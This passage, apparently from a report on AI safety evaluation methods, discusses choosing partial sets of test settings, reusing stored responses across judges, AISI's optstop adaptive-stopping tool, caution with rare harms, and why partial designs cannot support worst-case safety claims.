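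Evaluators should therefore choose settings based on what they already know. They can test every combination of the two or three features most likely to interact with the model, and only a fraction of the combinations of the rest. With five features, a well-chosen half of the 32 settings can separate each feature's influence on the model's effect from the joint influence of any two or three others. If a result looks surprising, evaluators can run the missing combinations needed to explain it.

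Evaluators can also save resources without leaving out any settings. They can apply several judges to the same stored responses, which costs far less than running the models again. They can start from a summary of earlier work instead of repeating a long task, as AISI did in both its simulated tests. They can also divide runs unevenly across settings. AISI has released a tool for this, optstop, which continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. Any such stopping rule needs care when harms are rare, because a series of identical results can look more precise than it is. Twenty safe runs in a row are still compatible with a harm rate of almost 14%.

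A partial design is least suitable for claims about the worst case. The combination that makes a model dangerous may be one that nobody tested, and a good estimate of the average would not reveal it. To claim that model A is safer than model B in every setting, an evaluator has to test every setting the claim covers or restrict the claim to the settings tested. A developer should also test the exact configuration it plans to release, even if the design would leave it out.
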